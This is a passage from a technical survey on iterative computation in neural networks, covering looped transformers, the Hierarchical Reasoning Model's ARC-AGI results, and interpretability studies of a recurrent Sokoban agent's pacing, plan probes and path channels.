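Longer inputs can also reveal what step a transformer has learned. In *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), small looped transformers follow chains of relations in a network of facts, such as from a person to their teacher and then to the teacher's employer. The models trained on chains of up to 12 relations, but researchers could still recover the expected information from the final position with 100% accuracy on chains of 15.

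They then replaced an internal state that seemed to guide the choice of the next relation. This reduced the rate of correct steps to 9.4% at the 14th relation in a chain of 20. The result suggests that the model reuses a step learned on short chains at positions it never reached in training. Changing the internal state tests the proposed mechanism more directly than comparing answers, which was the main evidence that DT-Net fills dead ends.

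A trained step can still fail when repeated too many times. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) calls the range in which iterations beyond training still help the "extrapolation window", and studies how training sets its boundaries on graph problems. The retrained 2021 networks trained with 30 iterations and did best on larger problems at around 40, so by this description their window was about ten iterations.

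The window need not be short. The same paper cites a 2026 proof by Wu and colleagues about a simplified looped transformer that learns the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it. This normally turns the vector toward the direction that the matrix stretches most. Running the trained block for longer performs more rounds of the method. Mathematicians already know why the power method converges, but for most tasks nobody has a comparable guarantee for the step a transformer has learned.

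A looped model can also do better than an ordinary one on longer inputs without solving them reliably. In *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025), a model with looped attention beat one with a single attention layer on artificial sequences longer than those in training. This result supports looping, but only in comparison with a weaker model.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

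Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a puzzle solver with 27 million weights and two repeated blocks. Both blocks are small transformers, and each has its own internal state. One updates at every step, and the other updates only after every *T* steps:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*) at every step

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L) after every *T* steps

Here *x* is the puzzle, *z*_L is the fast state and *z*_H is the slow state. If *T* is 2, the fast block runs twice, the slow block runs once, and the cycle repeats. After a fixed number of cycles, the network reads an answer from the slow state. This pass is called a segment, and the network can run several in a row. A learned stopping rule determines when to finish.

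The two speeds are meant to prevent the network from settling too early. Staying at a fixed point keeps the network stable once it has found the answer, but reaching one before then wastes the remaining iterations. In Wang and colleagues' design, the fast state can settle within a cycle. The slow state then changes, giving the fast block a new fixed point to move toward.

Training compares the network's answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the weights each time. The next segment starts from the state the last one reached, but gradients do not pass back into earlier segments. Like progressive loss, this trains the network to improve a partly finished answer, but it scores every segment in order instead of starting from a random point.

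Even within a segment, the program calculates gradients only through the last update of each block. It does this by replacing the inverse in the formula for equilibrium models with 1. In the earlier single-number example, this shortcut gives a derivative of 2, which has the right sign but is half the exact value of 4. The shortcut saves a lot of memory, but its justification assumes that the states have settled.

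Wang and colleagues tested the network on Sudoku-Extreme, whose puzzles require a standard solving program to backtrack 22 times on average, and on Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes with shortest paths longer than 110. The near-perfect Sudoku score came from training on the full dataset of 3.8 million puzzles, although Wang and colleagues describe the results on both tasks as nearly perfect after training on only 1,000 examples. An eight-layer transformer of the same size solved almost none of the puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, and 16.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on the full set.

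A network trained on Sudoku with a limit of eight segments became more accurate when the limit was raised to 16 at test time. But the test puzzles were no harder than the training puzzles. Wang and colleagues split a single collection of Sudoku puzzles into training and test sets, and all the mazes were the same size and had passed the same difficulty filter. The results therefore show that a network can benefit from running longer than it did in training, but not that it can extrapolate to harder problems.

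Other researchers have adopted the same puzzles. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) uses Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard to test a design intended to run far longer than earlier ones. Good results would show that the design is stable over many iterations, but testing extrapolation would require a separate set of larger or harder puzzles because these grids have a fixed size.

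### What drives the scores on ARC-AGI

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model became widely known for its score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. Each task in this benchmark gives a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark is unrelated to the ARC science questions in the Huginn tests.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, tested the model in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32% on a set of hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation considered the first score impressive for such a small model. It then removed or changed parts of the system to find out which mattered.

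The two speeds mattered little. When the researchers replaced both blocks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training method, the score came within about five points of the original's. The original model also does more computation with the same number of weights, which may explain part of the gap.

Repeating segments mattered much more. Allowing two segments in training instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training, which amortized much of the gain from iteration into the weights. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one. Running more segments at test time added less.

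The model also has to train on the test tasks. Its input is a new grid and a label for the task, without the task's example pairs, so it must learn the rule that goes with each label during training. The training data therefore include the example pairs from the test tasks, though not the answers to the test grids. When the researchers trained on these tasks alone, leaving out 560 others, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. So most of the score comes from learning rules for particular tasks, and the model can't attempt a task whose label it has not trained on.

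Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has about 7 million weights and uses one network instead of two. It refines a current answer and a working state over successive stages, with training feedback at each stage. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 awards and lists scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The simpler model's better results support the finding that the separate fast and slow blocks were not essential.

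The smaller model also depends on labels. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), replacing a task's label with a blank or random one reduces accuracy to zero. The released system also attempts 1,000 altered versions of each task, such as ones with rotated grids or swapped colors, and takes a vote. This scores almost 11 points higher than answering once. The final score therefore depends on voting and task-specific training as well as repeated layers.

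It is less clear what these networks do from one iteration to the next. When Wang and colleagues plotted their model's intermediate answers, the maze version seemed to mark several routes at once and then remove the bad ones. The Sudoku version filled in numbers and later changed them, which the researchers compare to a search that backtracks at dead ends. They do not claim to have identified the algorithm, and a network that gradually corrects one guess could produce similar plots.

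*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the internal states of the released Sudoku and maze networks, which could help tell these possibilities apart. For ARC-AGI, it only reads information out of the internal states, because the tasks differ so much that the effects of changing those states would be hard to interpret.

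## Sokoban agents that pace before they act

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model can revise its whole answer many times before giving it, but a Sokoban agent has to keep moving while it computes. One bad push can make the level unsolvable, so extra computation is most useful before the first push. Some trained agents walk in a circle before they touch a box, which lowers their reward but gives them more time to compute.

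### The DRC network

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and makes three internal passes, called ticks, for every move.

At each move, a small convolutional encoder turns the picture of the board into an array of numbers, which the three ConvLSTM layers process. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with a memory and learned gates that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. A ConvLSTM has a memory at every square of the board and computes each square's gates from that square and its neighbors.

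On each tick, the network runs its three layers in order. Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses on every tick. After the third tick, an output layer produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the reward still to come. The network keeps its memory between moves, so a level that takes 30 moves gives it 90 ticks in all.

The encoded board enters every layer on every tick, which is a form of recall. The network also feeds back the average and maximum of its internal values over the whole board, so some information can cross the board in a single tick instead of passing from square to square.

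The network learns by playing levels with model-free reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely when they lead to more reward than the network had estimated. Nothing in its design simulates the next board or compares sequences of moves, so any planning has to come from training.

The rewards follow a scheme from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017):

| Event | Reward |
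|---|---|
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Finishing the level | +10 |

The penalty for each step encourages fast solutions. The penalty for pushing a box off a target stops the agent from collecting points by moving the same box on and off the target. Guez and colleagues cite this scheme but give the step penalty as 0.01, which may be a misprint.

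With a penalty of 0.1 per step, solving a level in 30 steps earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that places three boxes and then stays stuck until the 120-step limit earns 3 − 12 = −9. Wasting a few steps therefore lowers the score much less than failing the level.

### Planning judged by behavior

Guez and colleagues expected a planner to make good use of extra time, handle a huge variety of situations, and learn from relatively little data. They trained several kinds of network and tested them on new Sokoban levels.

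| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Large feed-forward network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a spatial memory | 5% | 74% |

The imagination-augmented agent uses a learned model of the game to simulate future moves, but it did worse than the DRC, which has no such model. The plain LSTM also did worse, so recurrence alone was not enough. A memory laid out like the board seems to have helped a lot.

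When the researchers limited training to 10,000 different levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. The larger network also generalized better to levels with extra boxes. After training with four boxes, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate dropped 3.5 points on levels with seven, while DRC(1,1)'s dropped 18.5.

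These results show that the DRC learned something general about Sokoban, but an agent could achieve them without planning. The ResNet solved 96% of the test levels with no memory from one move to the next, and good rules of thumb for pushing boxes could also carry over to new levels. An improvement from extra time is better evidence of planning, because a fixed rule that maps each board to a move would gain nothing from seeing the same board again.

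### The gain from thinking steps

Researchers can give a trained network more time by repeatedly showing it the first board without carrying out the moves it chooses. Each repetition, called a thinking step, updates the network's memory and gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks.

Guez and colleagues added up to ten thinking steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels. The DRC networks solved about 5% more of the levels, while a plain LSTM did not improve.

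Later papers give a more exact gain of 4.7 percentage points, but for different numbers of thinking steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) attributes it to showing the first board ten times. The same figure comes from a replication by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an early version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the best number of steps they tried. They put the gain in the original study at 4.5 points, but the original paper gives only "about 5%", so the 4.7 points are probably the replication's result with six steps.

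The network can benefit from thinking steps even with only one tick per move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that five thinking steps let a DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick, solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels. A DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, gained only 0.8% from the same five steps, although they gave it 45 extra ticks instead of five. More ticks are evidently not enough if the layers can't use them well.

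Extra thinking time can also hurt performance on some levels. In the replication, six thinking steps let the network solve an additional 6.9% of all medium levels, but it failed 2.2% that it had solved without them, for a net gain of nearly five points. It found a faster solution on 19% of levels and a slower one on 5%.

### Why thinking before the first push helps

An agent that starts moving immediately also gets more computation with each move. After ten moves, DRC(3,3) has had 30 ticks even without thinking steps. But if it pushed a box into a bad position on the third move, the later ticks may come too late to fix the mistake. Thinking steps provide the computation while every box can still reach a target.

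One published example has four boxes, A to D. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. It then goes back for A, but by then B can no longer reach its target, so the level can't be solved. With six thinking steps, the agent pushes A into place first and solves the level.

To see whether this was typical, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured when each box reached a target in levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps. The first three boxes took longer to reach their targets than they had without thinking steps, while the fourth arrived sooner. The researchers interpret this as a change from greedy play to more patient play, in which the agent gives up some quick early rewards to keep the whole level solvable.

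The delay in placing the first three boxes is better evidence than the faster placement of the fourth. When the agent fails a level, it never has all four boxes on targets at once. A failed attempt can therefore count toward the fourth box's average only if another box came off its target earlier, so that average must come from an unusual group of failed attempts.

Across all levels, the agent got every box to its target sooner when it was given thinking steps. On levels it could already solve, the steps mostly prevented detours. In one example, the agent without thinking steps walked down, up and down again, then repeated part of this route before pushing any box. With six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and then solved the level the same way. This suggested that the detour had given the network time to compute.

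### Walking in cycles

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behavior pacing. They looked for cycles, in which the player and all the boxes return to the places they occupied earlier in the game. The agent they studied can move in four directions but cannot wait, so walking away and back is one way to get more ticks without changing the board.

Across the 50,000 medium levels in the validation set, the agent made 13,702 cycles, not counting duplicates. That is about one for every four levels, so the agent does not pace routinely. Most cycles began within the first five steps, when computation is most useful, but some began in the middle of a level.

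The researchers also trained a probe to read the planned box movements from the network's memory. They compared these plans with what the agent then did, using the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and mistaken predictions. The average score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% elsewhere. Cycles therefore tend to begin when the plan in the network's memory still predicts its later moves poorly.

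The plan also improves faster during cycles, with a reported gain of 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside them. An appendix to the revised paper gives 1.40 and 0.84, about the same ratio. The appendix figures use steps outside cycles from the same stages of play, so the difference does not arise only because cycles happen early, when plans improve fastest.

The values behind these averages vary widely, and the distributions for cycles and other steps overlap, so a poor plan does not reliably lead to a cycle, and many cycles begin with a fairly good plan. At 0.96 points per step, a four-step cycle improves the plan by only about four points, much less than the 17-point gap at the start. A plan that starts out worse also has more room to improve, which could explain part of the faster progress.

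### Replacing cycles with thinking steps

If cycles give the network time to compute, giving it that time another way should make the cycles unnecessary. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this by giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of every level. About 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In DRC(1,1), which also paces, more than 60% disappeared.

They then replaced individual cycles with thinking steps. Whenever the agent was about to begin a cycle of, say, four steps, they gave it four thinking steps instead, which left the final board and the number of extra ticks the same. In at least 60% of cases, the agent then followed exactly the same path for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training set.

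The replacement also usually removed the need for another cycle. In 82% of cases, the agent did not start a new cycle within a period as long as the one the researchers had replaced. For many cycles, then, the network could do the same work while the agent stood still.

The experiment does not show how much the extra ticks contributed to the matching paths, because an easy position might lead to the same moves with or without more computation. A useful comparison would be to remove the cycle and give the agent no thinking steps. Any drop in agreement would then measure the effect of the ticks.

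In another experiment, the researchers retrained the network with a do-nothing action that carried a smaller penalty than an ordinary step. The network replaced some of its cycles with this action, as one would expect if cycling had been a more heavily penalized way to wait. However, the share of levels it solved also fell from 70% to 60%, so some of the change in cycling may have come from other changes in how it played.

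### Whether pacing is deliberate

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues conclude that the network is "deliberately using more computation by pacing". The replacement experiments are good evidence that the network benefits from computation during cycles. But the word "deliberately" goes further, suggesting either that training selected pacing for this benefit or that the agent represents a need to think.

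The argument that training selected for pacing relies on the step penalty. A six-step cycle loses the agent 0.6 points, so training should discourage cycles that bring no benefit. In the earlier example, solving the level gave 20 points more than getting stuck. With the step penalty alone, six steps of pacing would be worthwhile if they raised the chance of success by more than three percentage points. The actual threshold is higher because training also discounts future rewards by 3% for each step of delay, which reduces the value of later rewards by about 17% over six steps.

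The trained network solves over 99% of new levels at the easier difficulty used in training, so pacing on every level would lose much more reward than it gained. Training could reinforce pacing only if the network did it mainly on levels where it helped. The low plan accuracy at the start of cycles and the small number of cycles both fit this idea.

But the same observations could arise without training having selected for the cycles, if the network always acts on its current plan, however incomplete. When the plan changes, the agent may turn around and walk back to where it started. Cycles would be most common at the beginning, before the plan has settled. Thinking steps would prevent many of them by letting the plan settle before the agent moves, and the agent would often continue along the same path afterwards.

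In one example from the revised paper, the agent appears indecisive. The researchers built a level with one box next to its target and two equally good routes for the agent. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and then went left, gaining little from the delay. When the researchers altered its memory to favor one route on the first step, it followed that route without turning back.

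Some cycles never lead to a solution. In one training level, two boxes on the right need different targets, but the agent tries to put both on the same one. It pushes one box into place, removes it to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. The researchers say such cases are rare. They also say some ordinary cycles are accidental, particularly in DRC(1,1), where a smaller share of cycles disappeared after thinking steps.

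The do-nothing experiment gives the best evidence for selection, because indecision alone does not explain why an agent would learn to stand still. It shows that training can favor waiting when waiting carries little penalty, but not that the original cycles arose for the same reason. Both explanations may be partly right. Cycles may have begun as a side effect of changing plans, and training may then have removed more of them where they did not help.

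There is little evidence that the agent represents a need to think. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the network's memory whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score was 31%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting yes. They conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is in a cycle.

This test is limited because the probes' training data left out the first five steps of each level, when most cycles begin. Being in a cycle is also different from needing more computation, so a network could represent how unfinished its plan was without representing that the agent had entered a cycle. A better test would look for a signal that predicts when extra time will help, then change that signal and see whether the agent starts or stops pacing.

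The agent might not need a separate signal to pace. An unfinished plan could directly affect the choice of move, making a step away from the boxes more likely than a push. Training could strengthen this tendency wherever it prevented serious mistakes. It would then have selected pacing for its usefulness, even though nothing in the network represented a decision to think for longer.

### Larger levels

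The DRC's output layer has separate weights for every square of a 10×10 board, so it cannot handle a larger one. The recurrent layers can, because they apply the same small filters at every position. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore kept the recurrent layers and replaced the output layer to test the network on larger levels.

The replacement uses a probe for each of the four moves. Each probe reads the memory at every square and scores how likely that move is to come next. A simple formula combines the average score, the highest score and the share of squares with a positive score into one total for each move, on a board of any size. This can work because squares all over the board carry information about the agent's next move.

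The researchers tested this version on levels designed by people, with up to 128 thinking steps. The table shows six of the 23 collections.

| Collection | Levels | Solved without thinking steps | Best result | Thinking steps at best result | Largest level solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 18×21 |
| Simple sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 | 16×19 |
| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 53.7% | 2 | 14×27 |
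| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 | 14×10 |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 | 13×19 |
| Sokoban | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 | None |

The largest levels the agent solved have almost four times the area of a training level, so its method is not tied to the original board size. But it solved no levels in six of the 23 collections. Size alone cannot explain these failures, because some of the six collections have levels no larger than 10×10.

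Thinking steps improved the best score in 11 collections, usually by a few percentage points. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the table gives the best result from several numbers of steps tried on each collection. The network solved one XSokoban level only after 128 thinking steps, or 384 ticks before its first move. It solved another level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, much like the maze networks that lose a correct answer when they keep running.

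The researchers also built zig-zag levels, in which the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a winding corridor. They made the levels larger by adding vertical lanes. The network solved every size up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 onward. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but could not find the rest of the path.

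The length of the route is a more likely cause of this limit than the total area, since the network solved some ordinary levels of 18×21. An ordinary large level may need only short pushes in different parts of the board, whereas a zig-zag level requires one long plan through every lane. A procedure that could extend a plan indefinitely should have handled one more lane, so the DRC's method extrapolates only to a limited extent.

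## Plans and search inside the Sokoban network

The DRC's memory holds something like a plan, which improves with extra ticks, but the network may not have found it by searching. Similarly, a driver can follow a printed route without comparing it to others, even though changing the directions would change where the driver goes.

### Plans, causal plans and search

Taufeeque and colleagues separate three ideas that the word "planning" often runs together:

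- A plan is a sequence of future actions.
- A plan is causally represented if a simple model can read it from the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the agent's later actions to match the edited plan.
- Search means generating several plans, which may be incomplete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

The second definition requires that the simple model *m* satisfy *m*(*z*, *s*) ≈ *a* on average, where *z* is the network's current internal state, *s* is a later position in the game, and *a* is the action the agent takes there. This must hold both for the original *z* and after researchers have modified it.

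A network can meet the first two definitions without the third. For example, it might always push a box sideways to the target's column and then up or down to the target. It could store this route, follow it, and take a different one if someone edited its memory. But it would never generate a second route or compare the two.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. It can make these predictions without a separate model of the game. By this standard, the network with the sideways rule has a plan but does not engage in planning.

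### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) and looked for two pieces of information at every square of the board:

- The agent approach direction is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game. Suppose a box stands on the second square of a corridor, its target is on the fifth, and the agent starts on the first. The agent will push right three times, so the box push direction is "right" on squares two, three and four and "never" elsewhere. After the first push, square two changes to "never".

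The researchers read these values with linear probes. Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers per square. For each of the five values, the probe multiplies a square's 32 numbers by 32 learned weights and adds up the results. It then predicts the value with the highest total. The probe has only 160 weights, too few to compute a Sokoban solution by itself.

As a check, the researchers trained other probes on the board instead of the network's memory, and these did much worse. Expanding a memory probe's input to include the eight neighboring squares helped very little. The network evidently stores what it will do at a square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

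The researchers then gave the agent five thinking steps before its first move, which added 15 ticks. Across 1,000 games, the probes' predictions improved during those ticks in all three layers.

A probe can find a record of the agent's likely moves in the network even if that record has no influence on what the agent does. To test whether the network uses the record, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent's behavior changes too.

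### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights to make these changes. If *g* stands for the 32 numbers at a square and *w* for the 32 weights of the value "down", the edit is

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

which makes the probe more likely to read "down" at that square.

The researchers tested this on levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that contained the boxes. In the other, it had to push a box to a target. Each set had 25 handmade levels, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200. When they did not intervene, the agent took the short route. To intervene, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated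 the experiment with random weights of about the same size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often on the agent's route, and their success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the last layer. Disturbing the memory along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent leave it, regardless of what the edit represents. The contrast with random edits is clearest for the box routes in the last layer, at 80.6% against 4.1%.

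These levels were simple, and the researchers renewed the "never" edits at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the hard set of standard levels. Their box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4% and identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They edited the memory by making the smallest change that raised the probe's total for the new direction to a chosen level, and set the totals for the other directions to zero.

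On average, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the network avoided a push that would have trapped the box against a wall. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. This second measure is fairer because it allows for such cases, but it is also easier to satisfy. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually abandoned the imposed plan and formed a better one.

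Their probe for the agent's own direction had much less influence, at 20.7% even on the easier measure. It reached 98.8% in the table above because the agent in those handmade levels was walking without a box, so only its own route mattered. On ordinary levels, the agent spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the plan for the boxes then largely determines where it walks.

### A plan without recurrence

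Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. The probe predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, close to the score for the DRC, although the levels were easier. It identified about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The ResNet computes its whole plan from scratch at every move. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's did not become more accurate as the game went on. It did improve within a single pass, with the scores of single-layer probes rising through the first four layers to 63.9%. The probe that read all the layers did much better, so different layers may hold different parts of the plan.

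A network can therefore contain a long plan without any recurrence. It is unclear from this result how the ResNet found its plan. Its layers could carry out a fixed number of steps of the process that the DRC repeats, or they could recognize good routes from familiar patterns. The reported tests only involved predicting the plan from the ResNet's activations, not editing them, so they show that the plan can be read but not that it affects the ResNet's moves. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that they trained.

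### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers, so it can reveal a plan without showing how the network stores it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study from the same group as the 2024 experiments, found a simpler description of how the network stores plans. The DRC(3,3) has 32 channels in each of its three layers, or 96 in all, and every channel holds one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and found that many each represent a single direction of movement. A strong value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

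They call 59 of these channels "path channels". Of these, 20 record the movement of boxes, 10 that of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next move or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves, while others are long-term and cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This separation helps when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel can hold the second push until the agent has made the first. The second push then moves into a short-term channel.

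To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the path group is larger, they also tried 37 random path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the information that the network needs from one step to the next.

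The researchers also edited the channels directly at 10,000 points in the game and measured how often they could make the agent take a different action.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
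| Earlier probe for box direction | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent direction | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning. Those channels pass the chosen move to the output layer, so changing them is almost the same as changing the move. The scores for the path channels matter more because they concern the plan itself. Box path channels did only slightly better than the earlier box probe, but with individual channels, researchers can also examine the weights between them to see how the network builds its plan.

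### How the network builds a route

These connections are convolutional kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. The study describes a process with six parts, several of which run at the same time:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent in the picture of the board. They activate path channels on nearby squares, which creates short pieces of route leading away from boxes and into targets.
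2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. For example, if a box has to move right from square five, the backward kernel activates "box right" at square four, because a push from there would bring the box to square five. Separate kernels add turns, but they are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
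3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets send negative signals to the path channels, which keep a route from running through a wall or past its target.
4. **Pruning.** The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones. When a route reaches a dead end, the negative signal travels back along it and weakens the earlier squares, so another route can develop.
5. **Selecting.** At any square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another. The strongest direction suppresses the others and becomes the plan.
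6. **Acting.** The network copies the box's route into the agent's path channels, shifted by one square to where the agent must stand. It then finds a route from the agent to the box and extracts the next move.

The extension kernels act as a partial model of the game because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The DRC's design includes no such model, so training must have produced it.

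The researchers followed the pruning step in a 20×20 level. As the route grew backward from the target, it came to a fork and continued straight, since the straight kernels are stronger. It then turned a corner and ran into a wall. The negative signal from the wall spread back toward the fork until the straight branch was weak enough for the other branch, which led to the box, to take over.

The researchers then made the negative values near that wall positive. The bad branch survived, and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 other levels, at places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The lower figure is expected because short-term channels also receive negative signals from competing directions.

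### Two equally good routes

In one test level, a box is above and to the left of its target. The agent can push it down then right, or right then down, and the two routes are equally good. The table shows the network's plan over time, with ticks counted from the start of the level.

| Tick | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | The beginnings of both routes are visible. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box's square. |
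| 3–5 | The straight kernels extend both routes, and the turn kernels carry them around the corners. |
| 6 | "Down" suppresses "right" at the box's square, which settles the first push. |
| 7–8 | The extension finishes, and the route that goes down first becomes stable. |

Inhibition can turn a tiny advantage into a clear decision. Suppose "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, and at each update the stronger direction gains half the difference between them while the weaker one loses the same amount. The values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, and 0.82 and 0.18. These numbers are illustrative, but the network's weights have a similar effect.

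When the researchers set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so inhibition through these connections normally removes one of them. The network settles on "down" in this case because that channel reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, not because the route itself is better.

The network can also choose the longer of two routes. The researchers built a level with a route of 7 squares and another of 13, and set the network's memory so that both routes were partly complete, with two squares left to fill in on each. The network chose the longer route, whose last squares ran in a straight line and so carried a stronger signal to the target. When the researchers left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

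The network usually chooses short routes because a route with fewer squares to fill in normally connects first and then suppresses the others. No part of the known mechanism counts the steps and subtracts the penalty for each one.

### Larger levels and other trained networks

The same mechanism helps explain why the DRC failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15×15. The network was trained only on small boards, and its kernels are just strong enough for the distances on those boards. On a 40×40 version of the level with the fork, the route faded after 10 to 15 squares.

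The researchers therefore multiplied the kernels that update the memory by a constant, without retraining the network. A factor of 1.2 let the network solve the 40×40 level and zig-zag levels up to 25×25. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably right.

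The factor has to be chosen carefully. If a route keeps 85% of its strength with each added square, only 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, which is enough to sustain the route. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, and the signal grows more than thirteenfold over 15 squares. The real network limits how large its values can get, but signals that are too strong can still prevent it from abandoning a bad route. The researchers saw this at 1.4, where the plan could no longer backtrack and activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

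To see whether another training run would produce the same design, the researchers examined four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random weights. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extended routes in both directions, and most also showed the pattern of mutual inhibition. An imperfect automatic method labeled the channels in these networks. Its F1 score for finding box and agent channels in the original network was 73.7%. The researchers compared channels and weights but did not repeat the ablations or edits. The design is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run, but all five networks share an architecture that favors local, square-by-square solutions.

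### Whether the process counts as search

Bush and colleagues had inferred much of this process by watching the plan change from tick to tick. They saw routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and concluded that the network performs something like parallel bidirectional search. A convolutional network can update every square together, whereas ordinary search programs usually extend one possibility at a time.

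They also saw signs that the network was evaluating its plans. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the plan had changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes were first assigned to the same target, and then one of them was reassigned.

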